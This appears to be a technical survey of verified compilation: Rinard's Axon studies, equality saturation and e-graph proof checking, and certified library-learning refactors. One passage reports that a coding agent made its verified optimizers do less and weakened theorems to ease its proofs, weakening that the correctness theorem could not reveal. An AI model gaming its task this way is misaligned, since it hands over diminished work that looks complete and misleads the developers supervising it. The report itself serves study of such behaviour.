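Rinard measured Axon on the Livermore benchmarks, a set of 24 numerical programs. The optimizers made the compiled programs more than five times as fast on average (geometric mean). The optimized programs were still 2.18 times slower than the output of GNU Fortran at its second optimization level.

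Compilation was slow too. The most demanding benchmark took 103 seconds to compile with optimization and about one second without. Checking certificates accounted for roughly 90 percent or more of the time added by the simpler optimizations, about 30 percent for dead assignments, and less than 2 percent for register allocation. Checking therefore adds relatively little time when the optimizer itself has a lot of work to do.

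Testing was still useful, partly because it found an error outside the proofs, in which Axon used a register that macOS reserves.

### How much more full verification costs

In a second study, *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had Claude Code build three optimizations twice, once with certificates and once with a full correctness proof. The optimizations were removing unreachable code, removing dead assignments, and replacing variables with known constants. The agent wrote the dead-assignment optimizer by extending the one for unreachable code, so the second row of this table covers only the extra work.

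| Optimization | Agent time with certificates | Agent time with full proof | Lines of proof added for full proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 4,348 |
| Dead assignments | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 8,158 |
| Known constants | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 6,131 |

Full verification took 8 to 20 times as long and used 9 to 25 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. It also needed more supervision. Rinard gave 117 prompts, compared with 23.

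The roughly tenfold difference leaves out changes to the checker, which took the agent another 3 hours and 55 minutes, longer than it spent on the three certificate-based optimizers combined. Including them reduces the ratio to between 3.5 and 4.3. Neither figure includes the original work of building the checker and its proof. The tenfold figure applies to a developer who already has a suitable checker. Someone who needs only one or two simple optimizations might do better to verify them directly.

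The agent also tried to make the proofs easier by making the optimizers do less, as it had sometimes weakened theorems while building Axon. At first it replaced unreachable instructions with halt instructions instead of deleting them, since deletion would have changed branch targets. The first verified dead-assignment optimizer handled three of the nine kinds of assignment, and removed an assignment only if nothing anywhere in the program read the variable. Rinard had these limits lifted over several sessions. Proving the correctness theorem could not have revealed them, because an optimizer that does nothing also satisfies it.

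The agent also chose slower data structures and algorithms for the verified versions. It used lists instead of hash tables, and it found dead assignments by repeatedly sweeping through the whole program until nothing changed. Rinard had it switch to a method that revisits only the instructions affected by a change, which made the analysis 137 times faster on average. Each such improvement required new proof work. After several rounds of improvements, the verified optimizers were still much slower than the unverified ones.

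Checking certificates also takes time, which often cancels this advantage. On the largest benchmark, the verified constant optimizer took 4.1 seconds, while the unverified one took 0.03 seconds to optimize the program and write a certificate, and the checker took another 0.40 seconds. But on small programs the verified version was usually faster. Rinard's timings add up to a shorter total with certificates on 11 of the 24 benchmarks for known constants, but on only one for unreachable code and dead assignments together.

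Rinard suggests combining several simple optimizations under one certificate to reduce checking time. He also suggests using certificates while an optimizer's design is still changing, then writing a full proof once it settles. This seems sensible, since a proof takes the most work when someone has to keep repairing it.

### How far these results carry over

Rinard, who proposed credible compilation in 1999, wrote both Axon studies alone. He supervised one agent working on one small language, and the comparison covers three simple optimizations. Another supervisor or model could get different ratios. He expects the gap to be wider for complex optimizations, which are harder to verify, but he did not test this.

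Work on a larger compiler suggests that full verification is becoming more practical. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues, including Rinard (2026), moved CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean with the help of coding agents. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active time to make the compiled programs faster. Without further human input, the model designed three new optimizations, proved them correct, and added them to the compiler while preserving its overall correctness theorem. On 29 test programs, the compiled code took 11.7 percent less time to run than the original CompCert's. That figure may not hold for other software, because the model could measure its progress on the same 29 programs.

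Wang and colleagues did not build certificate-based versions of these optimizations, so their results do not show whether Rinard's tenfold difference still holds. They kept CompCert's approach to register allocation.

Two of the new optimizations copy parts of a program so that the compiler can specialize each copy. GPT-6 Astra wrote one proof for both, and it holds for any rule that decides where to use each copy. A developer can therefore tune that rule without changing the proof, much as Rinard's agent changed the register allocator, and the compiler has no certificates to check for these optimizations.

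## Equality saturation: checking a rewrite with equations

A student who simplifies (a × 2) / 2 to a can justify the answer with a chain of equations, each applying one rule of algebra. For edits to expressions, such a chain is a much simpler certificate than the maps and invariants that Rinard's optimizers produce. Finding the chain is harder, because applying one rule can prevent another from applying. Many processors shift faster than they multiply, so an optimizer might first turn a × 2 into the left shift a << 1. The expression is now (a << 1) / 2, and a rule that cancels the two 2s no longer applies. Compiler writers call this the phase-ordering problem.

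Tate, Stepp, Tatlock and Lerner introduced equality saturation in 2009 to avoid the phase-ordering problem, in which the order of a compiler's optimizations affects the quality of the final code. When the method rewrites an expression, it keeps both the old and new versions and records that they are equal. It stores them in an e-graph, a data structure from the late 1970s that SMT solvers also use.

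### Nodes, classes and congruence

An e-graph is made of e-nodes and e-classes. Willsey, Nandi and colleagues (2020), in *egg*, define an e-node as an operator with a list of arguments, and an e-class as a set of e-nodes known to be equal. A variable or a number is an e-node without arguments. Each argument of an e-node is a whole e-class, so one e-node can represent many expressions. For example, if an e-class holds three ways of writing 2x, a single e-node that adds this e-class to itself represents nine different sums.

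Two operations build the graph. `add` inserts an expression, reusing any e-node that already has the same operator and arguments. `merge` combines two classes once a rule shows they are equal.

One merge can lead to others. Suppose the graph holds f(x) and f(y) in separate classes, and a rule merges x with y. Equal arguments give equal results, a property called congruence, so f(x) and f(y) have to merge too, and so does everything built from them in the same way. Willsey and colleagues' library, egg, restores congruence after each batch of rules instead of after each merge, which saves a lot of time.

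The saturation loop is short:

```
saturate(graph, rules, limit):
    repeat:
        matches = all places where the left side of a rule fits
        for each match:
            new = add(right side of the rule)
            merge(class of the match, new)
        restore congruence
    until nothing changed, or the limit is reached
```

### From (a × 2) / 2 to a

Take these four rules:

```
shift:    x × 2        ->  x << 1
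regroup:  (x × y) / z  ->  x × (y / z)
cancel:   x / x        ->  1
unit:     x × 1        ->  x
```

Each capital letter below names a class. The loop applies rules in batches, but one at a time is easier to follow:

```
start     P = {a}   Q = {2}   R = {P × Q}   S = {R / Q}
shift     T = {1}             R = {P × Q, P << T}
regroup   U = {Q / Q}         S = {R / Q, P × U}
cancel    U joins T:          T = {1, Q / Q}
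                              S = {R / Q, P × T}
unit      S joins P:          P = {a, R / Q, P × T}
```

S is the class of the whole expression. The shift rule adds a second way to compute R but leaves P × Q in place, so the regroup rule still applies. In the last step, S merges with P, the class of a, which proves the whole expression equal to a under these rules. P now contains an e-node that has P as an argument. This cycle lets a finite graph represent the endless series a, a × 1, a × 1 × 1 and so on. Another pass changes nothing, so the graph is saturated. An optimizer would then extract the expression in P that takes the least computation, which is a.

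### Turning the loop into an equivalence check

To check an edit, a tool inserts the old and new expressions into one e-graph, runs the loop, and accepts the edit if both end up in the same class. For example, an edit might replace (a × 2) / 2 + b with a + b. Once the steps above have merged (a × 2) / 2 with a, congruence merges the two sums without a rule about addition.

*Equality Saturation* (2010) proposed using this check on the output of any compiler, one function at a time. Stepp, Tate and Lerner presented a validator of this kind for LLVM in 2011. The method can be faster than a general solver on problems that consist only of equations. Willsey and colleagues used egg to repeat part of a project that had relied on the Z3 solver to verify equations for optimizing deep-learning models. Z3 took 24.65 seconds and egg took 1.56.

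If the two expressions do not merge, they may or may not be equal. Without the regroup rule, the loop would saturate with (a × 2) / 2 and a in different classes, just as it would for a and a + 1. The tool may also reach its limit a few steps before two equal expressions would merge. Unlike an SMT solver, an e-graph cannot produce a counterexample.

Adding rules is one way to miss fewer equalities, but each rule has to be true. Programs can help find these rules. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), tools such as Ruler list candidate expressions and check which pairs are equal. The paper's own method generates rules while comparing implementations of large deep-learning models.

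### A rule that fails on machine integers

An 8-bit signed integer ranges from −128 to 127 and wraps around when a result is too large. If a is such an integer and equals 100, a × 2 wraps from 200 to −56, and half of that is −28. The new code returns 100, so the e-graph has merged two expressions that give different results.

The regroup rule is at fault because it divides before multiplying, which removes the overflow. Simplifying (a × 2) / 2 to a is valid for mathematical integers, which never overflow, but the general regroup rule is unsafe even for these integers if division rounds down. With x = 3, y = 1 and z = 2, (3 × 1) / 2 rounds down to 1, while 3 × (1 / 2) becomes 3 × 0, which is 0. A better rule for integers would turn (x × y) / y into x when y is not 0. For machine integers, it would also have to require that x × y does not overflow.

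A false equality can spread through the whole graph. Suppose the graph contains 0 / 0. The cancel rule makes it equal to 1, and another plausible rule, 0 / x → 0, makes it equal to 0, so 0 and 1 are in the same class. If the tool also has the rules x → x × 1 and x × 0 → 0, then every x equals x × 1, which equals x × 0, which is 0. All the classes merge into one, and the check accepts any edit.

Herbie is a tool that searches for more accurate versions of floating-point formulas. *Target-Aware Implementation of Real Expressions* (2024) gives the example of √(x+1) − √x, which Herbie turns into 1 / (√(x+1) + √x). *Better Together* (2023) reports that some of Herbie's rules were unsound, which caused numerous bugs and kept Herbie from running saturation for longer. Deleting those rules made Herbie useless on a large part of its benchmarks, so *Better Together* kept them but let each one apply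 only where an analysis had established its condition, for instance that a denominator is not 0. Even so, the unsound rules led to more accurate formulas in 135 cases. Using unsound rules may be reasonable for a tool that measures the accuracy of its candidates afterwards, but an equivalence checker cannot use them.

In *Automating Datapath Verification and Bug Correction via Equality Saturation*, Morini, Coward and colleagues put similar conditions on rules for arithmetic circuits. Their e-graph records the bit width of each operator's inputs and result. Doubling an 8-bit signed number can take nine bits, so a suitable condition would allow the simplification to a if the product has nine bits but not if it has eight.

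Undefined behavior can make a rewrite valid in only one direction. In C, replacing (a × 2) / 2 with a is a refinement, but the reverse is not, because a × 2 can overflow. An e-class doesn't record direction, so once the two expressions share a class, the check accepts both edits. A tool for C therefore needs rules that are true equalities, or some way to record the direction.

### Getting a proof out of the graph

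An answer of "same class" is only as reliable as the code that matches, merges and restores congruence, and that code is heavily optimized. Flatt, Coward and colleagues (2022), in *Small Proofs from Congruence Closure*, therefore extended egg to produce certificates. Whenever egg joins two e-nodes, it records the reason, which is either a rule or congruence. Within each class these records form a tree, so exactly one path connects any two e-nodes. To prove them equal, egg follows the path and lists the rules along it. Where a link comes from congruence, egg inserts a proof that the arguments are equal. The example gives:

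```
(a × 2) / 2
  = a × (2 / 2)     regroup
  = a × 1           cancel
  = a               unit
```

The shift rule does not appear because the path never uses it. A checker needs only these lines and the rules, not the e-graph.

The path through the tree can be longer than necessary. If egg records a = b, then b = c, and then a = c, it leaves the last equality out of the tree because a and c are already connected. The proof of a = c then takes two steps instead of one. Flatt and colleagues keep the omitted equalities and search for a shorter path.

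This is harder than finding the shortest route on a map, because the length of a congruence link depends on the proof inside it, which may contain further congruence links that share steps with others. Finding a proof with the fewest distinct equalities is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. Flatt and colleagues make the problem easier by counting a repeated step every time it occurs, which means that each link has a length of its own. An exact solution can still take time proportional to the fifth power of the number of equalities. Their practical method has three steps:

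1. Estimate the length of each congruence link from the original tree, where only one path is possible.
2. Find the shortest path using these estimates.
3. Repeat the search inside the congruence links on that path, up to ten times in all, and use the tree's own proofs for the rest.

Flatt and colleagues tested a practical method and an exact method of generating proofs on 3,571 problems taken from Herbie. The proofs were on average 72.8 percent as large as Z3's. The practical method took about 39 milliseconds per problem, while the exact method took about a second and produced proofs that were only slightly shorter.

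Proof length matters most when each step is slow to check. Intel used egg to optimize circuits and then had a commercial equivalence checker compare the circuit before and after every step. For one multiplication circuit, the shorter proof cut the whole process from 4.7 hours to 2.3. The checker also guards against false rules, because it compares the actual circuits. If the regroup rule had changed an 8-bit result, that step would have failed the check.

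Morini and colleagues use the same arrangement to compare two circuits that engineers have already designed. The e-graph supplies intermediate designs, so the commercial checker only has to prove that neighboring designs, which differ slightly, are equivalent. On one multiplier, the checker alone gave no answer in 24 hours, but with the intermediate designs the whole job took 0.24 seconds. Checking was also faster on four of the other five benchmarks, by up to 6.4 times, and slightly slower on the easiest.

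### A verified checker for egg's proofs

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Checking Equality-Saturation Merge and Extraction Certificates*, describe a checker that they proved correct in Isabelle. They published it in July in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of Isabelle developments. The checker reads the text that version 0.11.0 of egg prints when a user requests an explanation. In this format, which puts operators before their arguments, the proof above would be:

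```
(/ (* a 2) 2)
(Rewrite=> regroup (* a (/ 2 2)))
(* a (Rewrite=> cancel 1))
(Rewrite=> unit a)
```

Each line after the first marks the part that changed and names the rule. A reversed arrow in the mark means that the rule is applied from right to left. To check the third line, the checker looks at the marked position in the second line and finds 2 / 2. It matches this against x / x, which gives x = 2, applies the rule itself, and confirms that the result is a × 1. It rejects a line with two marks or an unknown rule. A misread line is harmless because the checker accepts a proof only if its own replay leads from the expected first expression to the expected last one.

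The main theorem states that if the checker accepts, then a chain of applications of the given rules, forwards or backwards, connects the two expressions. Two further results go beyond single chains:

- **Reused merges.** A proof can cite an earlier merge instead of repeating its justification. The checker reads the merges in order, and each may cite only those before it, so two false equalities cannot justify each other.
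- **Extraction.** For a finite e-graph without cycles, the checker computes an expression of minimum cost among all those in a class. If the user also supplies certificates for the e-nodes, a theorem guarantees that this expression equals the class's reference expression. The saturated graph for (a × 2) / 2 has a cycle, so this result does not apply to it as it stands, although the four-line proof still passes.

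Ramos and colleagues did not verify egg's own algorithms, but the validity of an accepted chain does not depend on them. The user still has to show that the rules are true and that the expressions faithfully represent the program. If regroup is among the rules, the checker accepts the four lines above even when a is an 8-bit integer, because the theorem covers only what follows from the rules, not machine arithmetic. Rules that run custom code, which may include rules with a bit-width condition, also need an adapter before the checker can read them.

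### Rules that are theorems

A proof assistant can close part of this gap by accepting only rules that someone has proved. In *Bridging Syntax and Semantics of Lean Expressions in E-Graphs*, Rossel and Goens (2024) connect egg to Lean. The user lists equations that are already theorems in Lean, egg searches for a chain of them that connects the two sides of the goal, and the Lean kernel checks the finished proof. Contributors to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large mathematical collaboration, used this tool and another prover based on egg.

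Rossel and Goens describe their search as partially unsound, but the kernel rejects any false proof that results. The unsoundness comes from bound variables, such as a function's parameter, which appear in almost all the code that an agent edits. One function may compute x + 1 for a number x, and another may compute "not x" for a truth value x. If the e-graph stores both parameters as the same e-node, a rule that turns the number x into 1 · x also changes the second function, which then multiplies a truth value by 1.

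Researchers are working on e-graphs that treat such variables properly. *Typed Flexible-Arity Slotted E-Graphs* (2026) pairs such an e-graph with a separate certificate verifier written in Java. The paper's Lean part replays one fixed example, so it does not establish that the verifier handles other cases correctly.

### Loops in HEC

Rules of arithmetic do not help when an edit reorganizes a loop. *HEC* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents an equivalence checker for programs in MLIR, a compiler format from the LLVM project that can represent loops and arrays directly instead of as jumps and addresses. HEC turns each operation into a node in a graph and renames variables by order of appearance. A loop becomes a counter, with its start, end and step, and a block for the body. The block lists, in order, every result that nothing else in the body uses. Writing to memory produces no result,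 so HEC gives each write a dummy result to keep the writes in order. The graph is the same whether the program defines a constant used by the loop inside the loop or before it, so HEC needs no rule to accept moving the constant.

The block does not list a memory read whose value a later operation uses. But moving a read past a write to the same address can change the value it returns, and Yin and colleagues' description does not explain how the graph represents the two orders differently.

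HEC has 62 fixed rules for arithmetic and logic, such as replacing "not (a and b)" with "(not a) or (not b)". For loops, it generates rules specific to the program. Unrolling, for instance, copies a loop's body so that each round does the work of several. A fixed rule cannot cover this because the number of copies varies. HEC looks for loops that might be related by unrolling and uses Z3 to check the conditions. If they hold, it adds a rule for those loops.

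Unrolling by 2 turns a loop from 0 to 101, excluding 101, into two loops. The first runs from 0 to 100, excluding 100, in steps of 2 and has two copies of the body. The second handles the last element. The condition on the counts holds because 101 = 50 × 2 + 1. If someone unrolled the code twice, HEC undoes one layer, generates new rules from the result, and tries again.

Yin and colleagues tested unrolling and tiling, which splits a loop into blocks, on 12 numerical programs. They also have patterns for joining two loops into one and for flattening nested loops. Checking a single unrolling or tiling took less than a minute. Checking two unrollings, by 16 and by 8, took between 32 seconds and about six minutes. In a separate test, HEC compared a benchmark of 108,012 lines in 38 minutes, but the changes affected only arithmetic and logic, so that time does not apply to loop changes.

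HEC also exposed two errors in mlir-opt, MLIR's standard optimizer. One involved a loop that runs from n + 10 up to 2n. If n is 5, the loop starts at 15 and ends at 10, so it should never run, but after mlir-opt unrolled it by 2, the leftover loop ran once. The other error came from joining a loop that copies each element of an array into the next position with a later loop that adds 1 to every element except the first. A four-element array that starts with 7 should end up as 7, 8, 8, 8. In the joined loop, each copy includes the addition from the previous iteration, so the result is 7, 8, 9, 10.

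HEC reports that two programs differ whenever it cannot merge them and has no more rules to generate, so its verdict alone would not have established either error, whereas concrete inputs like these do. Yin and colleagues say that HEC never accepts two programs as equivalent when they differ. They assume that its rules and loop patterns are correct, and the claim also depends on Z3, egg and the translation from MLIR being correct.

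### Growth and side effects

Rules add to an e-graph and never remove anything, so, as *MCTS-GEB* (2023) points out, a tool has to keep the graph from using up memory. Even two simple rules can make the graph grow exponentially. Suppose one rule reorders sums, with x + y → y + x, and the other regroups them, with (x + y) + z → x + (y + z). If the starting expression is a sum of n different variables, the saturated graph has a class for every non-empty subset of them, or 2^n − 1 classes, and 3^n − 2^(n+1) + 1 additions. For ten variables that is 1,023 classes and 57,002 additions. For twenty it is about a million classes and 3.5 billion additions.

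Real runs therefore often stop at a limit and miss any chain that needs one more step. An agent could help by supplying the intermediate expressions that led to its edit, since several short searches take much less computation than one long one. This would not be enough to show that merge sort can replace insertion sort. That proof needs induction on array length, and saturation can only chain together rules it already has.

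Congruence is also valid only if equal arguments give equal results, which is false for operations with side effects. Suppose `read()` returns the next number a user types. Two calls look the same, so the e-graph stores them as one e-node, and the rule x − x → 0 turns `read() - read()` into 0. The usual fix is to give each such operation an extra argument that represents the state of the outside world, and have it return a new state. The second call then has a different argument from the first, so the rule no longer applies.

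An optimizer that works this way must also extract a program that performs every effect once and in the right order. This is still a research problem and is the subject of *Efficient Extraction for Effectful E-Graphs* (2026). An equivalence checker doesn't need to extract a program, but its translation must still include the states. Programs built from pure functions, whose results depend only on their arguments, avoid both problems. In such programs, e-graphs can also help find repeated code worth moving into new library functions.

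## Checking library refactors in program-search systems

Some agents solve problems by searching for programs. In library learning, they move code that several solutions share into a new function, rewrite the solutions to call it, and use it in later searches. The rewrite should preserve behavior and is one of the easiest to certify, because replacing each call with the function's definition should restore the old program. But the new function also changes what the agent searches through, so the agent may behave differently even if none of its stored programs do.

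### Search, compress, search again

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe the best-known system of this kind. Each task is a handful of examples, such as lists paired with their sorted versions. DreamCoder starts with a small set of built-in functions and values, called primitives, and repeats three phases:

1. It tries programs in order of how likely a neural network rates them, until it finds some that fit the examples or runs out of time.
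2. It looks for code that its solutions share, and adds this code to its library as new functions.
3. It generates practice tasks from random programs built with the library, solves them, and trains the network on these solutions and on earlier ones.

On list tasks, DreamCoder built around 20 new functions, each using earlier ones. It first learned to filter a list, then to find the maximum, then the nth largest number, and finally to sort by taking the nth largest for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sorting program makes five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program written only with primitives makes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

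DreamCoder also learned to edit text. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7 percent of 108 test problems before learning and 79.6 percent afterwards. Both the trained network and the library contributed to this improvement.

### How three systems find shared code

DreamCoder, Stitch and babble search for functions that reduce the combined size of the library and the rewritten programs. If the library's size did not count, a system could move every program into its own function and appear to have compressed everything.

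Suppose one of DreamCoder's solutions doubles every element of a list and another subtracts 1 from every element. They differ only in an inner expression, `x + x` in one and `x - 1` in the other. To expose what they share, DreamCoder reverses one step of evaluation, rewriting `x + x` as `(z → z + z)(x)`, a small function applied to x. The small function can then become an argument, leaving `map`, which applies any function to every element of a list. DreamCoder considers all refactorings within three of these reverse steps, about 10^14 in this example, and stores them in a shared structure with a million nodes.

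Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, skip the refactoring and construct the new function directly. Their tool, Stitch, starts with an empty function and fills it in piece by piece, keeping track of where the unfinished function matches. Take three expressions from their example:

```
3 + (2 + 4) * 2
3 + 4 * (3 + x)
2 * (3 + x * (2 + 1))
```

The pattern `3 + ?` matches in four places, and `3 + a * b` matches in three. Filling in a gap never adds matches, so the total size of the matching expressions is an upper limit on what any completed version could save. Stitch abandons an unfinished pattern when this limit falls below the best saving it has found so far. Here it chooses a function that returns `3 + a * b`.

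Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder on DreamCoder's own compression tasks, used about a hundredth of the memory, and usually produced libraries that were at least as good. But it compares expressions as written, so by itself it cannot match `7 * 2` with `2 * a`. *AbstractBeam* (2024) describes this as giving up some completeness in compression for efficiency.

*BABBLE* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) overcomes this limit with user-supplied equations. Its tool, babble, puts the programs into an e-graph, applies the equations, and looks for the most specific pattern that fits two expressions. Given 2 + 1, 1 + 3 and the law x + y = y + x, it can treat the second expression as 3 + 1 and propose a function that adds 1. It uses an approximate search to choose several functions at once, whereas Stitch finds the best single function and then searches again for the next.

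Cao and colleagues compared babble with DreamCoder on 173 benchmarks from five domains. Babble consistently compressed the programs more, and it was 10 to 100 times faster even though it used one processor core and DreamCoder used eight. In the two domains where they supplied equations, babble did better than DreamCoder even without the equations, and better still with them.

They also ran babble on four collections of 250 drawing programs each, which were too large for DreamCoder. Sizes in this table count every operator, number and variable, and the compressed sizes include the library.

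| Collection | Original size | Compressed without equations | Compressed with equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts and bolts | 19,009 | 2,059 | 1,744 |
| Vehicles | 35,427 | 6,477 | 5,505 |
| Gadgets | 35,713 | 6,798 | 5,037 |
| Furniture | 42,936 | 10,539 | 9,417 |

Equations made the results 11 to 26 percent smaller, and no run took more than about two and a quarter minutes. Some of the nuts-and-bolts programs scale a shape by a factor of 1, which has no effect on the shape but makes the programs look more like others. When Cao and colleagues removed these scalings, the compressed size without equations rose to 2,215. With equations it stayed at 1,744, because one of the equations sets any shape equal to itself scaled by 1.

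### Putting the definition back

Suppose the stored programs are `2*x + 1` and `x*3 + 1`. The system adds the function f(k, x) = k*x + 1 and rewrites the programs as `f(2, x)` and `f(3, x)`. To check this, a checker replaces each call with the body of the function, putting the arguments in place of the parameters:

```
new program     expanded        old program
f(2, x)         2*x + 1         2*x + 1
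f(3, x)         3*x + 1         x*3 + 1
```

The first program passes without a solver or an invariant because the expansion matches the old text symbol for symbol. The second program does not match, so its certificate needs one more line, which applies the law k*x = x*k to the product. The certificate then shows that the two programs are equal if the law holds. It holds for machine integers, even when the product wraps around, but not for matrices.

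The system could have avoided citing the law here by writing `f(x, 3)`, which expands to exactly `x*3 + 1`. This isn't possible when the constant is part of the function. If the library contains `h(x) = 2*x + 1` and an old program is `x*2 + 1`, no call to `h` expands to the old text, so the certificate has to cite the law.

Cao and colleagues prove, for a simplified language, that any program babble's compression rules produce expands back to the original, which is the fact this check relies on. When babble also uses equations, the result expands to a program that is equal to the original under those equations. A complete certificate would therefore contain the expansion and a chain of equations linking it to the original. Babble is built on egg, which can print such chains, and the Isabelle checker for egg's proofs could in principle check them. Someone still has to show that the equations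 themselves are true. Cao and colleagues used between 7 and 17 equations in each domain where they supplied any, few enough to prove one by one in a proof assistant. Those proofs could be reused for every later refactor in that domain.

Expanding everything down to the primitives can take a lot of time and memory, because library functions call one another. If each function adds together two calls to the previous one, thirty layers expand to about a billion copies of the argument. A checker can avoid this by checking each round of compression separately, expanding only the newest function and comparing the result with the previous round's programs and library.

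### When the text matches and the behavior differs

Matching text is enough to establish equal behavior if the code is pure, typed and terminating. An argument then has a single value, and it doesn't matter when the program computes it, how often, or whether it uses the result. Most programming languages allow more than this, and they compute a function's arguments before calling it. In such a language, each of these refactors passes a check that simply pastes the definition back, yet each can change what the program does:

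| Problem | Old program | New function | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | `read() + read()` | `d(a) = a + a` | `d(read())` |
| Evaluation order | `p() - q()` | `r(a, b) = b - a` | `r(q(), p())` |
| Exceptions | `if n != 0 then 1/n else 0` | `s(c, a) = if c then a else 0` | `s(n != 0, 1/n)` |
| Name capture | `map(y → y + y, xs)` | `t(a, xs) = map(y → y + a, xs)` | `t(y, xs)` |

The first new program reads one number and doubles it, while the old one read two numbers. A compression system may propose functions like `d` because passing a repeated argument only once saves space, and Stitch counts this saving. The second new program runs `q` before `p`, which matters if both print something. The third computes 1/n before checking the condition, so it fails when n is 0. If the argument ran forever instead of failing, the new program would hang, which is why the code has to terminate.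 Languages such as Haskell, which compute an argument only when it is needed, avoid this third problem.

In the fourth case, suppose the surrounding code has its own variable called `y`. The new program adds that outer `y` to every element, while the old one doubled every element. Pasting the definition in as text confuses the two variables. A correct checker first renames the inner one, which gives `map(w → w + y, xs)` and does not match the old program. Stitch avoids the confusion by referring to variables by position instead of by name, and it discards any match in which an argument would depend on a variable defined inside the new function. Bowers and colleagues proved in Rocq that their matching procedure is correct. The proof does not cover Stitch's Rust implementation, so expanding Stitch's output is still worthwhile.

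Expanding a recursive function never ends, and functions can become recursive through small steps that each look correct. Suppose h(x) and p(x) are both defined as 2*x + 1. A system could replace the body of p with a call to h, and the body of h with a call to p. Each replacement is valid under the other function's old definition, but after both, neither function returns. Letting each function call only older functions prevents this, and DreamCoder's library has this layered structure. Recursion inside a primitive such as `map` does not interfere with expansion, because the checker does not expand primitives.

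Types can rule out functions applied to themselves, whose expansion may also go on forever. They also determine which equations apply, since some equations that hold for numbers don't hold for matrices.

### Programs that agree only on their examples

Babble's comparison with DreamCoder used a weaker kind of equality, which treated all solutions to the same task as equal. DreamCoder often keeps several solutions to a task, and Cao and colleagues put them all into one class of the e-graph so that babble could pick whichever one shared the most code with other programs.

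Two programs can fit the same examples and still compute different functions. If every list in a task's examples happened to be in increasing order, "take the first element" and "take the minimum" would both be solutions, but they give different answers for the list 3, 1, 2. Recording them as equal could also wrongly change programs for other tasks, because the e-graph would treat the two functions as interchangeable everywhere. A program that takes the first element of each of several lists could end up taking each list's minimum instead.

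This is harmless in an experiment that measures compression. To certify that a refactor preserved a program's behavior, a system would have to record which solution was in use before the refactor and compare the new program with it. Otherwise the certificate could show only that the new program still fits the examples.

The same treatment is sound when a program has no inputs. *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (Ren, Guan and colleagues, 2026) adapts babble's method to chord progressions. Its programs are harmonic analyses that each generate one fixed phrase, and it treats all programs that generate the same phrase as equal. The phrase is all that such a program produces, so programs that agree on it are fully equal.

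### The same programs, a different agent

Even when every stored program passes the check, the next search will run differently. In a system with ten primitives, all equally likely at each step, there are 10^5 = 100,000 candidate programs with five nodes, including combinations that are not valid programs. `2*x + 1` is one of them, because each operator, number and variable counts as a node. After the system adds h(x) = 2*x + 1, it has 11 choices for each node. `h(x)` has two nodes, so it is one of 11^2 = 121 candidates. A five-node program that does not use h is now one of 11^5 = 161,051, up from 100,000.

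Suppose the system tries the shortest programs first and has time for 120,000 attempts. Before the change, it could try all 111,110 programs of up to five nodes. After the change, it tries all programs of up to four nodes in 16,104 attempts. These include `h(x) * x`, which used to need seven nodes and might have taken millions of attempts to find. But the system reaches only about 65 percent of the five-node programs before its time runs out. If a task's only short solution is among the other 35 percent, the system can no longer solve it.

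Ellis and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms. The difficulty of a search is roughly its breadth (the number of likely choices at each node) raised to the power of its depth (the number of nodes in the program). New library functions reduce the depth but increase the breadth. Training the network reduces the breadth, because the network learns which functions suit which tasks. If it narrowed the choice to four likely functions per node, a five-node program would be one of 1,024 candidates.

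In every domain tested, DreamCoder solved more new tasks than versions without library learning or without the network, and deeper libraries correlated with more solved tasks (a correlation of 0.79). However, the total number of solved tasks can rise even when some individual tasks become unsolvable.

The agent may also give a different answer to a task that it can still solve. Suppose the only example turns 1 into 3, and 3 is not a primitive. Before the change, the system might return `x + 2`, which has three nodes. After the change, the system tries `h(x)` first because it has only two nodes, and `h(x)` also fits the example. For an input of 5, `x + 2` returns 7 and `h(x)` returns 11.

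The certificate establishes only that each stored program returns the same result with the new library as it did before, on every input, provided that the cited equations hold. It does not cover which programs the agent will find next, how long the search will take, or which of several fitting programs the agent will return. Adding a function changed the behavior of the agent itself, viewed as a program that takes tasks and returns solutions, so any claim that the agent has improved needs separate evidence. Developers can limit losses by keeping every solution the agent has already found, and they can detect some losses by running the new search on old tasks.

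### Libraries written by language models

*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies library learning to ordinary Python code. Its method, Librarian, groups programs that seem to share structure and has OpenAI's o4-mini language model propose eight refactorings of each group. Each proposal contains new library functions and rewritten programs. Librarian discards proposals that fail its tests and picks the remaining one with the shortest description length, meaning the one most predictable to another language model. If no proposal qualifies, it keeps the original code.

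Unit tests are the only check on behavior. A proposal qualifies if each program passes at least as large a share of its tests as before. A new program may therefore fail a test that the old one passed, as long as it passes another that the old one failed.

Kovačič and colleagues evaluated Librarian on part of MiniCode, their benchmark for this kind of refactoring, using human solutions to programming-contest problems with about ten tests per solution. Librarian cut the description length by 47 percent, and its refactored programs passed 90.67 percent of their tests, 6.33 percentage points more than the originals. The higher pass rate means that some refactored programs give different answers from the originals on at least some tests, so those refactors did not preserve behavior. The changes may well be bug fixes, but a checker for behavior preservation would have to reject them.

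Expansion would be hard to use here because Librarian's model can rewrite the rest of a program while it introduces library calls, so replacing those calls with their definitions may not restore the old text. Python code can also have all the problems in the table above. One function in Librarian's libraries reads a line of input and splits it into integers, so a checker would have to confirm that the new program makes these input calls in the same order as the old one.

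Kovačič and colleagues also tested general coding agents on the contest problems. They give two pass rates for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 82.5 percent in the text and 93.9 percent in the full results, so it is unclear whether this agent beat Librarian on correctness. Claude Code increased the description length by 7 percent. Another model, codex-mini, reduced it by 13 percent, but it may have only added a library file without refactoring the programs. In all eight collections with detailed results, its code had the same pass rate and number of branches as the original, and about 230 more tokens.

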